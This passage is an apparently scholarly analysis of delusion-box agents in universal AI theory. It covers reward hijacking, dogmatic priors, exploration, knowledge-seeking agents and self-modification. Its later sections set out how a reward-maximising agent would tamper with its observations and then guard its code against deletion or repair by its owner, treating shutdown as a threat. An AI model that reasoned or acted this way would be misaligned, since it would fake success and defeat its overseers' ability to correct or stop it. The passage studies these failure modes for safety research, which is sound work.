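The interviewer illustrates Turner's objection with dog breeding. A breeder can pick the best-performing dog from each litter without any of the dogs learning that they are being selected. Similarly, reward might determine which agent emerges from training without the agent wanting reward or thinking about it. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to learn what counts as success as it goes along. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some of its observations as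 evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with those observations. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

Turner's objection may hold for trained systems, but it does not apply to AIXI. AIXI's utility function explicitly includes the reward, the agent considers every computable hypothesis about where the reward comes from, and its value recursion accounts for the value of information. For a universal agent, the assumptions about bias and cost are the doubtful ones.

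Cohen's chess example shows how a bias toward simple models can lead an agent to favor the distal model over the proximal one. The distal model for a chess program is that winning brings reward. The proximal model has to include a planet with a computer on it that simulates the game and issues the reward, which takes far more bits to describe. The program also has no obvious way to test the proximal model by moving pawns. A rational agent in this position would not spend time investigating which model is true.

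A robot that works among cameras and computers, by contrast, has to model them anyway to do its job, so the proximal model seems to add little to the length of its description. The ten bits in the example above are therefore more realistic for an agent with a detailed model of its surroundings than for one with a narrow task.

Designers could try to create the bias on purpose. One of the interviewers suggests holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen answers that this requires some signal, such as a button, and that the proximal model can include it, so that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This makes the model longer, which lowers its prior weight, but it still fits the data. Cohen leaves open whether enough such measures could make the agent disregard the proximal model.

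### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually do about as well as possible, on average over time, in every computable environment, but Orseau refuted this. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so it can act in ways that stop it from getting more evidence. Orseau points out that a system that only predicts a sequence does not have this problem, because its predictions do not affect what it observes.

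A small example, simpler than Orseau's construction, shows how this happens with the box. The robot again earns 0.5 by honest work, counts reward over the next ten steps and loses 0.1 for a failed attempt. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to a certain instruction operating a box. If the instruction does operate one, each attempt has an even chance of starting the box, which then keeps working.

As before, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than about 2 percent. This chance is half the probability that the box exists, so the robot should try whenever that probability is above 3.9 percent. Each failure halves the odds:

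- Before any attempt the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2, and the robot tries.
- After one failure they are 1 to 8, or 0.111, and it tries again.
- After two failures they are 1 to 16, or 0.059, and it tries once more.
- After three failures they are 1 to 32, or 0.030, and it goes back to cleaning.

Cleaning looks the same whether or not the box exists, so the probability then stays at 0.030 and the robot never makes a fourth attempt. If the box exists, one robot in eight would fail three times in a row and never find it, despite making no error.

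We can also alter the world so that the box never responds to the first three attempts and always responds to the fourth. The robot's history up to the third failure is the same as before, so the robot stops at the same point, one attempt short of a permanent reward of 1. Orseau's result relies on a similar pair of worlds, which are identical until the agent stops exploring and differ afterwards. He extends the result to agents with infinite horizons and to every static prior (one the designer fixes in advance). A better prior may help the agent in a particular world but cannot remove the problem in every world.

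The result does not show that AIXI would usually miss a delusion box. In the example, seven robots out of eight find it.

### A prior that keeps the agent away from the box

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI may not make even one attempt. Take any computable policy π, such as "clean the floor and leave the box on the identity function". Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to bring more than some small reward ε per step. (They discount future rewards and scale all values to lie between 0 and 1.)

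Their construction starts from AIXI's usual mixture environment, ξ. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment in ξ still has a positive weight in ξ′, so the prior is still universal, and the agent's hypotheses include worlds in which the box works perfectly.

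As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, and their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so deviating is worth no more than

ε / (1 + ε)

which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε by assumption, so the agent follows it.

With ε = 0.01, the robot assigns hell a probability of about 0.99. It expects 0.5 per step from cleaning and at most 0.0099 from reprogramming the box, so it never touches the box or finds out that the threat was empty. It would reprogram the box only if its expected reward from cleaning fell to 0.01 or less. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell can make AIXI conform to any ideology.

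P(DB) is a poor predictor of this agent's behaviour, because the agent might consider a box quite probable and still believe that using it leads to hell. The probability that using the box would bring full reward is at most 0.0099.

For pure prediction, the choice of universal Turing machine matters little, because it changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. On the machine that produces the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, an interpreter for the ordinary machine takes at most seven bits, but those seven bits can determine the robot's behaviour for as long as cleaning yields reward.

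Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, which seems right for a machine designed around a single policy. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They mention that Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily each simulates the others, but no such distribution exists. Requiring short interpreters in both directions would limit the bias, but it would need a reference machine, which someone would also have to choose.

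Even so, the result refutes any unconditional version of Statement 1. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) cite Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". This goes further than Ring and Orseau's argument, which assumes that the agent explores, because AIXI with a dogmatic prior could clean floors forever.

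Ordinary Bayesian agents escape these traps in one class of environments. Leike and Hutter note that such an agent's value approaches the best possible value if the agent can observe the full state, can get from any state to any other, and looks further and further ahead as time passes. No mistake is permanent in these environments, and a growing horizon eventually makes almost any experiment worthwhile. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner always looks the same number of steps ahead, so it does not meet the last condition.

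### Agents with added exploration

A designer can also make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random, each with probability equal to its current weight, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. It then updates the weights and picks again.

The robot that stopped after three failures still gives the unreliable box odds of 1 to 32. A Thompson sampler with these odds would pick a world with the box about once in 33 draws and then make the fourth attempt. A sampler with the dogmatic prior would follow π in about 99 percent of its draws, but in the rest it would act on an environment from the ordinary mixture and might well deviate. A single reward above 0 after a deviation permanently rules out ν.

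Theorists have proved that the expected gap between the value a Thompson sampler achieves and the best value it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero, provided that the true environment has some prior weight and the agent discounts future rewards suitably. In Ring and Orseau's model the best value is always 1, because the box is always available and nothing can destroy it, while honest work yields less. A Thompson sampler in such a world must therefore eventually use the box or find some other way to get full reward. The exploration premise need not be assumed for this kind of agent, though the theorem doesn't specify when the discovery will happen.

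Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to a Bayesian agent in a different way and has a slightly weaker guarantee. The gap between its value and the optimal value, averaged over time, goes to zero whichever universal machine supplies the prior. Leike and Hutter are not sure that this guarantee is desirable, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap where rewards are low but nothing better remains available.

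Cohen and colleagues let a human mentor do the exploring. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), either maximises the reward for the current episode or hands the whole episode over to the mentor, with probability

min(1, η · IG)

where IG is the amount of information it expects to gain and η is a constant. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn and the probability of handing over falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI learns to predict the consequences of the mentor's policy and of its own, and that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

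These theorems don't cover actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes. If the mentor never reprograms a delusion box, the exploratory episodes may reveal nothing about it. To keep the agent safe without relying on this ignorance, Cohen and colleagues seal it in a room with its operator and end the episode when the operator leaves. Seizing power outside then could not raise the agent's reward, even if it knew how.

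## Goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents with the box

An agent can benefit from a delusion box without a reward signal, as long as its utility depends on what it observes. In Statements 2 and 3, Ring and Orseau argue that goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents will use the box, and in Statement 4 that a knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use it. They again assume that the agent has explored enough to assign the box whatever probability the argument requires, which can be very small for a goal-seeking agent.

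### A shortcut to the goal

Suppose a cleaning robot's goal is to see three pictures in a row, of a clean kitchen, a clean hall and a clean bedroom. It can see them after ten steps by cleaning the rooms, or after only three by programming the box to output them. The goal depends only on the robot's observations, so the fake pictures satisfy it just as well as the real ones.

Let s be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and L the number of steps the honest route takes. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so success is worth 2^(−s) with the box and 2^(−L) without it. (The horizon function as defined makes both values twice as large, which does not affect the comparison.) If the robot gets nothing when there turns out to be no box, then

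v(box) ≥ P(DB) · 2^(−s)

v(no box) ≤ 2^(−L)

and the robot is certain to prefer the box when

P(DB) > 2^(s − L)

With s = 3 and L = 10, the threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8 percent. The corresponding bound for a reinforcement learner that earns 0.5 by honest work was 66.7 percent.

L cannot be smaller than s, because honest work also has to produce a satisfying string, one observation per step. If the two are equal, the threshold is 1 and the robot gains nothing by using the box. A designer could exploit this by writing a goal that only a complete record of the work satisfies, such as ten consecutive pictures of the rooms getting cleaner. The robot could fake the pictures, but it would still need all ten. This protection assumes that honest work is sure to succeed. If the robot had only a 90 percent chance of finishing the job, it would do better to fake the pictures whenever P(DB) exceeded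 0.9.

Ring and Orseau's claim that their condition is easy to satisfy once s is smaller than L is too strong when the difference is small, because a shortcut that saves one step still requires a probability above 1/2. But each further step saved halves the threshold. Even at prior odds of 1 to 1,024, a shortcut that saves eleven steps justifies an attempt before the agent has any evidence. Statement 2 therefore depends much less on prior exploration than Statement 1 does. The agent still has to know which instructions operate the box, and for each bit it has to guess, the shortcut must save one more step.

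The weakest step in the argument is the bound on v(no box), which assumes that the honest route takes L steps whether or not there is a box. For Statement 1, Ring and Orseau were more cautious and allowed honest work to earn the highest possible reward in a world without a box. With the same caution here, the honest route could be as short as s steps in such a world, and the condition would become

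P(DB) > 1 / (2 − 2^(s − L))

For lengths of 3 and 10, the figure is about 0.502 instead of 0.008. The lower figure is more realistic, because there is no obvious reason why rooms should be quicker to clean in a world where the robot cannot falsify its pictures. But the lower figure depends on this assumption about the world and doesn't follow from the agent's definition.

### A signal without surprises

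Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 3 uses the bound that the prediction-seeking agent makes at most about −log₂ ρ(q) wrong predictions in an environment q.

The bound holds because the agent predicts the observation with the most weight behind it. Any other observation has no more weight than the predicted one, so it has at most half of the total. After an error, the agent discards every program that expected anything other than what it observed, which at least halves the remaining weight. It never discards the true environment, so the total never falls below that environment's weight. If the total starts at 1 or less and the true environment has weight 2^(−10), the agent makes at most ten errors.

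*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007), which Ring and Orseau cite, proves a closely related result for deterministic environments. At each step, the predictor gives some probability to everything except what actually happens. The sum of these probabilities over all time is at most the natural logarithm of 1/ρ(q), which is about 693 for an environment of weight 2^(−1000). Because the sum is finite, the predictor must eventually become almost certain of what comes next.

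These numbers are upper limits, and the agent may make far fewer errors in a particular world. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that error bounds of this sort are tight for some collections of environments and some weights, so nobody can improve them in general.

The halving also depends on the agent taking its predictions directly from ρ. AIXI would choose a prediction as it chooses any other action, and *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* derives only a much weaker bound for it, because an error is guaranteed to eliminate just one program. The prediction-seeker chooses its other actions to maximise utility but still takes its predictions from ρ, so each error halves the weight regardless of those actions.

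Suppose that the true environment has weight 2^(−1000), while all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−50). Ring and Orseau reason that the agent makes fewer errors learning that it is in some environment with a box than learning exactly which one. In this example, it might make 1,000 errors learning the whole environment but only 50 learning that there is a box. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as the same blank picture at every step, and makes no more errors, so it might avoid 950 errors by using the box.

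The figure of 50 is the weak point. An error halves the total weight, but this doesn't necessarily favour the environments with a box. Suppose that each possible world has a version with a box and a version without, and that the box takes 50 more bits to describe. If the agent wrongly predicts the colour of a sofa, it discards both versions of every world with the wrong sofa. The odds of a box stay at 1 to 2^50, even after 950 such errors. Only evidence about the box itself, such as a spare bit that keeps matching a pixel, changes these odds. The error bound therefore limits how many errors the box can prevent, but does not show that the agent will discover the box early enough to prevent any.

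However, the agent may not have to wait until environments with a box hold half the weight. Suppose it predicts 90 percent of its observations correctly and tries the blank-picture program even though it considers a box very unlikely. It still predicts an ordinary picture, so if there is no box, the attempt does not reduce its accuracy. If there is one, the agent mispredicts the first blank picture and predicts all the later ones correctly. Over n steps it makes n − 1 correct predictions instead of 0.9n, which is an improvement if n is greater than 10. An agent with a horizon longer than 10 steps should therefore try the program however improbable the box is, as long as a failed attempt has no other effects. At an accuracy of 99 percent, the horizon has to be longer than 100 steps.

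In a deterministic world, a prediction-seeking agent will learn to predict everything correctly after a finite number of errors. If it finds the box only after that, it has no reason to use it, because the box can't improve its predictions. The case for Statement 3 is much stronger in a noisy world. If one pixel of the picture flickers at random, the agent will mispredict about half the pictures for as long as it watches, and blank pictures would prevent all of these errors.

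A prediction-seeker may not need a delusion box to avoid surprises. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent whose goal is to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where its observations are the same whatever it does. A cleaning robot, for example, could park with its camera against a wall. Removing the box would therefore not give it any more reason to clean.

### Why programmed observations teach so little

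The knowledge-seeking agent prefers observations that eliminate as much weight as possible. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked, because the agent already knows whatever it would put into its own observations. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

Suppose four environments remain, all with equal weight and all containing a box. They differ in whether the kitchen light is on and whether the door is open, and the robot can check one of these at each step. If it leaves the box on the identity function, each check eliminates half the remaining weight, so a quarter is left after two steps. If it programs the box to show blank pictures, all four environments produce the same blank pictures, and the robot eliminates nothing. A more elaborate program, such as one that displays the digits of pi, is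 just as uninformative to an agent with unlimited computation, because the agent can work out the digits in advance. An agent with limited computation might not be able to do this, and might count the output of its own random-number generator as new information.

Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 4 generalizes this example. Observations that the agent programs itself can at best eliminate the environments without a box, so they cannot reduce ρ(h) below the combined weight of the environments with one. In the sofa example, that combined weight is 2^(−50), while an agent that observes the inner environment can bring ρ(h) down towards 2^(−1000). The two utilities differ by less than a millionth of a billionth, but the agent always picks the action with the highest value.

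Statement 4 covers only the optimal variant, and the word "consistently" allows for experiments. A program that turns the picture blank is an excellent test of whether there is a box. A knowledge-seeker would want to run that program, but would have little reason to run it again after learning the answer.

The argument also assumes that using the box prevents the agent from learning about the inner environment. This holds only if the box's program discards information. If the program merely recodes it, for example by swapping black and white, the agent can recover the original. The agent is therefore indifferent between such a program and the identity function, and which one it runs depends on the tie-breaking rule. By Ring and Orseau's definition, an agent that always saw the world in negative would be using the box consistently, even though it would not be deluded in the ordinary sense.

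The horizon function creates a more serious exception. At step t, the agent cares only about what it will know at step t + m. Suppose m is 10 and the robot has only the light and the door left to learn about. It can watch a blank picture now and still check both by step t + 10, so it loses nothing by waiting. At the next step the deadline moves to t + 11, and the robot again loses nothing by waiting. If it breaks ties in favour of the box, it will postpone the two checks forever. In a complex world this could happen only after the agent had learned nearly everything, because until then each step spent watching a blank picture would leave it knowing less at the deadline.

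Elsewhere in their paper, Ring and Orseau make stronger claims than Statement 4. They write that the learning agent will avoid constant use of the box, and conclude that a knowledge-seeker will not deceive itself by using it. But they don't prove this for the learning agent, which they only expect to behave like its optimal variant. Orseau (2011) provided some support the same year in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proving that the gap between a knowledge-seeker's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero for a class of horizon functions. Unlike AIXI, a knowledge-seeker doesn't have to weigh exploration against reward, because its only goal is to explore.

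### When noise passes for knowledge

In his 2015 book, Hibbard adds two conditions to the argument for Statement 4. The agent must be unable to predict the environment, and the box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. If the agent could already predict the environment, it would learn no more from the real world than from the box.

To see why a random box is a problem, suppose there are four possible pictures. The agent expects the first with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A picture with probability p leaves a share p of the weight, so the expected share that remains after looking at the room is

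0.7² + 3 · 0.1² = 0.52

If the box picks one of the four pictures at random, the expected share is

4 · 0.25² = 0.25

The agent tries to minimize this share, so it prefers the random box. The expected share is smallest when all observations are equally probable, as they are in the random box. It is larger in an ordinary room, which looks much the same from one moment to the next. The random box also never stops producing unpredictable observations, whereas the agent will eventually have learned everything it can from the room.

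Ring and Orseau's definition excludes a random box, because the box's program always turns the same input into the same output. But randomness could still come from the inner environment. Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he said one could well regard as self-delusion. A knowledge-seeker watching static might therefore end up as detached from its surroundings as a prediction-seeker facing a wall.

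*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines a knowledge-seeker without this defect, called KL-KSA. Its hypotheses can include chance, and it values an observation by how much it expects the observation to change the weights of the hypotheses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this kind of agent information-seeking and contrasts it with the entropy-seeking agent, which values observations for being improbable and closely resembles Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker.

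Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, A and B, with equal weight, and will next observe either light or dark. The table compares three things it could look at. In all three cases, light and dark are equally probable overall.

| Source of the observation | Probability of light under A | Probability of light under B | Value to an entropy-seeker | Value to an information-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
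| Static on a television | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| An unreliable sensor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| A reliable sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The entropy-seeker has no preference among the three. The information-seeker chooses the reliable sensor and gives the television no value, because static is equally likely under both hypotheses and leaves their weights unchanged. For the same reason, it would ignore a box once it knew that the box produced random pictures, since every remaining hypothesis would assign those pictures the same probabilities.

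Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not count noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This is a much stronger form of learning than in Leike's result for AIXI, which covers only the policy that the agent is following. They also report toy experiments in which the agent behaved as they expected. Because the new agent has a different utility function, their result does not support Statement 4 as Ring and Orseau wrote it, but it does support the underlying idea that an agent can value knowledge in a way that neither a blank screen nor a random one satisfies.

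According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two kinds of knowledge-seeker coincide if all the candidate environments are deterministic. An observation can then be uncertain only because the agent does not know which environment it is in. The original agent is therefore sound in the setting Ring and Orseau intended it for, unless its probabilities add up to less than 1, as they may when some programs stop producing output. In that case, it can fail to seek knowledge even in a deterministic world. Both works illustrate this failure with two environments that only one action can distinguish.

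Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard is unconvinced, because its utility function is very specialised and designers want agents for many other purposes. He also warns that it would still have reasons to take harmful actions that help with almost any aim, such as seeking control over other agents. His objection seems right. A knowledge-seeking robot would scrub a floor only if it could learn something by doing so. It resists the box because it wants information for its own sake, and if a designer also gave it a cleaning goal, it could use the box to fake success at cleaning.

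### What each agent gives up

Three of the four agents have reason to use the box, but only the reinforcement learner can use it without losing information about the world. Ring and Orseau write that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves, and consider this closer to human drug use.

The goal-seeking agent has to falsify only the parts of its observations that its goal refers to, and it may need to do so only briefly. If the goal were to see a green light on a control panel, the agent could change the colour of the light and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. In the three-room example, it has to replace whole pictures, but only for three steps. It can reach its goal only once, so every action afterwards is worth 0, and the tie-breaking rule determines whether it ever observes the real world again.

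To keep a perfect score, a prediction-seeking agent has to block every observation it isn't sure to predict, which includes anything that could tell it something new. If it lets through one pixel that is equally likely to be light or dark, it will mispredict half of its observations. Returning to the world also becomes less attractive with time, because the rooms change while the agent isn't looking and it would make more errors when it looked again. Nothing in this model can damage the agent, so it doesn't need to watch for threats and loses nothing it values by staying blind.

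The table compares the four agents. The conditions for the first three are Ring and Orseau's.

| Agent | What it gains from the box | Condition for using it | When this fails | Its view of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward of 1 at every step | P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄) | Honest work already earns 1 | Can stay complete |
| Goal-seeking | An earlier success | P(DB) > 2^(s − L) | The honest route is certain to work and just as short | Loses whatever the goal refers to, until it reaches the goal |
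| Prediction-seeking | Fewer errors | Environments with a box hold more than half the weight | It already predicts everything | Loses everything it cannot predict, for as long as it uses the box |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge about the box itself | Does not use it consistently | The box can produce random observations, or the agent can postpone learning at no cost | Stays complete, apart from experiments |

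## Why an agent with the box protects its own code

The argument that a reinforcement learner will use the delusion box relied on the assumption that nothing could delete or alter the agent. Ring and Orseau removed this assumption in two stages. The environment can only read the agent's code in their companion paper, but can also rewrite it in the delusion paper.

### The Simpleton Gambit

LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer in Orseau and Ring's thought experiment as an action that brings more reward than the agent could get in any other way, but leaves it able to take only some default action afterwards. An environment can make such an offer with only read access to the agent's code, because it can inspect the code and give the reward only if the agent has really changed.

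A utility maximiser would accept, according to LessWrong, because accepting brings the highest possible utility. The change is a detriment only if intelligence is worth having for its own sake, and none of the four agents values it that way. Each of them assigns utility to histories, and a history is worth the same whether an intelligent program or a simpleton chose the actions in it. What an agent will accept therefore depends on what the environment offers:

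- A reinforcement learner that earns 0.5 per step by honest work and counts the next ten steps expects a total of 5. If the simpleton would receive 1 per step, the total is 10, so the agent accepts.
- A goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment will show the simpleton the right observations sooner than the agent could have obtained them itself.
- A prediction-seeking agent accepts an endless series of identical blank pictures. The predictions come from the prior ρ, which stays in the agent's utility function, so the simpleton doesn't have to predict anything.
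- A knowledge-seeking agent that still has something to learn turns down all of these. But it would accept a stream of observations that eliminated more weight by its deadline than its own exploration could.

The knowledge-seeker is more vulnerable to the gambit than to the delusion box, because an environment can offer it real information, while the box can only show it what the agent itself has programmed.

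LessWrong also warns that an agent that accepts an offer that was never genuine ends up with a very low payoff, because it can no longer act. If an unpaid simpleton earns nothing, the reinforcement learner in the example should accept only if it thinks the offer is more likely than not to be genuine. The same agent would try a delusion box at about a 2 percent chance of success because, unlike a simpleton, it could go back to work after a failed attempt.

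### Code that the environment can rewrite

In the delusion paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment and give each action a third part:

aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ, c′ₜ⟩

As before, dₜ is the program for the box and aᵉₜ is the ordinary action. The new part, c′ₜ, is a description of the program that the agent wants to be at the next step. The environment is free to ignore it. The agent receives

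oₜ = ⟨o″ₜ, cₜ⟩

where o″ₜ is the output of the box and cₜ is the code that will actually run next. The original code is c₀. A computer outside the environment, infinitely fast and beyond anyone's reach, runs whatever code it finds there. This is the least realistic part of the model, and Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, had the environment do the computing instead.

The code cₜ does not pass through the box, so the agent always receives its true current code, even though it can falsify everything else it observes. In a real machine, a program that checked its own code would have to read it from some memory or sensor, and the program might be able to falsify that reading too.

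An agent that may be replaced can no longer assume that it will make its own future choices. Ring and Orseau therefore change the value recursion:

vₜ(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))], where h′ = hao

Here c is the code in the observation o, and c(h′) is the action that code would take next. The old equation had a maximum in place of c(h′), because the agent assumed that it would act as well as possible later. Now the agent works out what its successor would do. If the successor is a simpleton, the agent fills in the simpleton's actions and judges the result by its present utility function u.

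According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016), the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of self-modification and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future. The new recursion meets both conditions. An agent that follows it will not ruin its prospects through lack of foresight, but it will still accept a gambit if the reward is large enough.

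The recursion never ends if the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead. To predict its own next action, the agent must know what it will prefer one step later, when the last step it considers will also be one step later. That preference depends on its choice at the following step, and so on. A fixed final step ends the recursion, and the numerical examples below assume one.

### An agent whose only aim is to survive

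Ring and Orseau define a survival agent as a baseline for comparing the other agents. Its utility is 1 at every step where cₜ = c₀ and 0 at every other step, and it has the same horizon function as the reinforcement learner. Even correcting an error in the agent's code, or replacing the code with a faster program that behaved identically, would reduce the agent's utility to 0, just as deleting the code would.

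Such an agent has some reason to explore, because understanding its surroundings better helps it avoid danger. But an intact survival agent already has the highest possible utility, so exploring can help only by preventing a later threat, and exploring may itself be dangerous.

Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 5 that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. They construct a world with two actions, 0 and 1. Action 1 is always safe. If the agent chooses action 0, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and restores it at the next, so the deletion works like a low reward. Once the agent considers this world probable enough, it never tries action 0 again, even if the action would now be harmless. Orseau had previously used the same proof technique for AIXI.

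Suppose the cleaning robot is a survival agent that counts the next ten steps. Each time it has pressed a certain button, its code has vanished for one step. It still gives a probability p to the idea that the next press will disarm a threat, which would otherwise delete it for five of the ten steps. Pressing again is worthwhile if

5p > 1 − p

which means p must be greater than 1/6. Every failed press lowers p, and once p has fallen below 1/6 the robot leaves the button alone. If the next press would have worked, the robot learns of the threat only when the threat deletes it.

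Ring and Orseau consider it intuitively clear that the survival agent would avoid the delusion box's interference, because the agent values information about threats to its code and the box provides none. The agent also cannot use the box to fake its survival, since cₜ bypasses the box. The claim applies only to box programs that discard some information, because a program that passed on all of it in an altered form would do the agent no harm.

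Ring and Orseau allow one exception, for worlds that modify an agent unless it uses the box. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of the box, which says that the inner environment cannot read the program the agent sends to the box. Such a world would need another way to tell whether the agent was using the box. It might read the agent's code and predict what program the agent will send.

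### When full reward requires intact code

Statement 6 is that an optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box is equivalent to an optimal survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for it in a special case, which has five premises:

1. Only two programs can ever run: the agent's original code c₀ and a simpleton.
2. The simpleton always takes the same action in the inner environment, always asks to remain a simpleton, and always makes the box output 0, so its reward is 0.
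3. The program for the box is part of each action, so whatever code is running has to send it again at every step.
4. The informative part of the observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.
5. Both agents know the true environment and have the same horizon function.

If the original code acts at step t, it programs the box to output a reward of 1, since any lower reward would be suboptimal. If the simpleton acts instead, the reward is 0. The reinforcement learner's reward is therefore 1 exactly when its original code is intact. The survival agent's utility is also 1 at exactly those steps, so the same behavior is optimal for both agents.

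The survival agent's utility at step t depends on cₜ, the code that the environment returns at the end of the step, while the reinforcement learner's reward depends on cₜ₋₁, the code that acted during it. A reinforcement learner that counted only the current step would lose no reward if its code were deleted at the end of that step, but a survival agent would lose utility. This one-step mismatch disappears if the survival agent looks ahead one fewer step.

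The utility functions of the reinforcement learner and the survival agent are equivalent only once the reinforcement learner programs the box correctly. Before that, an intact reinforcement learner that left the box on the identity function might receive a reward of 0.2, while an intact survival agent would have a utility of 1. Afterward, the two agents make the same choices in the inner environment and about their own code. They still treat the box differently, because the survival agent's utility doesn't depend on the reward the box displays.

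The fourth premise is unnecessary for the optimal agents if the environment is deterministic, because an agent that knows such an environment can calculate everything it will observe. It matters for a learning agent, which has to anticipate threats. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that the learning agent will behave similarly to the optimal one and should be identical to it in the limit, but their Statement 5 casts doubt on this. If a learning survival agent can stop exploring before it has found the best way to stay intact, so can a reinforcement learner that has adopted the same aim. The two learners might well end up behaving alike, but not necessarily like the optimal agent. Deletion is also hard to learn from when the environment never restores the code.

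### Guarding without giving up reward

A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can protect its code without losing any reward. At each step, the agent sends both a program dₜ and an ordinary action aᵉₜ. Since the program secures the reward, the agent no longer needs the action for that and can use it to protect its code.

Suppose the cleaning robot runs a 1 percent risk at each step that something will delete its code for good, and that it can reduce the risk to 0.1 percent by spending the step on guarding itself. If the risk per step is p, the expected number of steps at which the robot is still there to act, out of the next n, is

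(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

With the box, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step its code stays intact. Over 100 steps, its expected total reward is about 63 if the risk of modification is 1 percent per step, and about 95 if guarding the code lowers that risk to 0.1 percent. The robot has no reason to use its ordinary actions for anything else.

Without a box, the same robot never guards itself. It earns 0.5 for a step of cleaning and nothing for a step of guarding, and it cannot do both at once. If it guards itself at the first step, it gives up 0.5. The robot would earn about 31.5 over the remaining 99 steps, and guarding reduces the risk of losing that by 0.9 percentage points. The protection is worth 0.009 × 31.5, or about 0.28, so the robot cleans instead. It also cleans at later steps, when it has less to lose. A more distant final step wouldn't change this, because an unguarded robot's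 future earnings never exceed 50, which makes the protection worth at most 0.45.

In this example, the robot with the box always protects itself and the honest robot never does, although both face the same danger. This difference depends on guarding taking up all of a robot's time. If the honest robot could permanently lower the risk by fitting a lock in a single step, it would do so, giving up 0.5 in reward to gain nearly 16. Any agent that expects future reward has some motive to stay intact. The box strengthens that motive by raising the reward at stake, and it removes the work that would otherwise take time away from self-protection.

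Ring and Orseau conclude that agents with the box become "mere survival agents", which try only to avoid states where the environment could modify their code. For a robot's owner, this may be worse than a robot that has stopped cleaning, because the owner is part of the inner environment, and an attempt to switch the robot off or repair it is therefore another threat to its code.

### A box that keeps paying

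Statement 6 depends mostly on its second and third premises, that the box needs a new instruction at every step and that the simpleton gives it a bad one. If the box instead remembered its last program and kept delivering a reward of 1 after the robot's code was deleted, the robot would lose no reward through the deletion. The value recursion would count those rewards in full, because they are part of the history whichever program is running.

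The table also shows intermediate cases. The 100 steps and the two levels of risk stay the same, and only the reward per step after deletion varies.

| Reward per step after deletion | Expected total at 1% risk | Expected total at 0.1% risk | Gain from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 31.8 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 97.6 | 15.9 |
| 0.9 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The second row could describe a repair, in which the owner replaces the robot's code with a program that leaves the box alone, cleans the floor and earns 0.5. The first premise of Statement 6 excludes this case because it allows only one alternative program, which earns nothing. If repair is possible, the robot still has a reason to resist it, but that reason is only half as strong as its reason to resist deletion.

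The equivalence between the reinforcement learner and the survival agent could also break down completely if there were a third program that only told the box to output 1 at every step. If nothing threatened this program, the reinforcement learner would not object to becoming it, but the survival agent would resist. This is the Simpleton Gambit again, which a reinforcement learner accepts if the simpleton will keep receiving reward. If the simpleton won't, the learner protects its code, and in both cases it is maximising the same sum of rewards.

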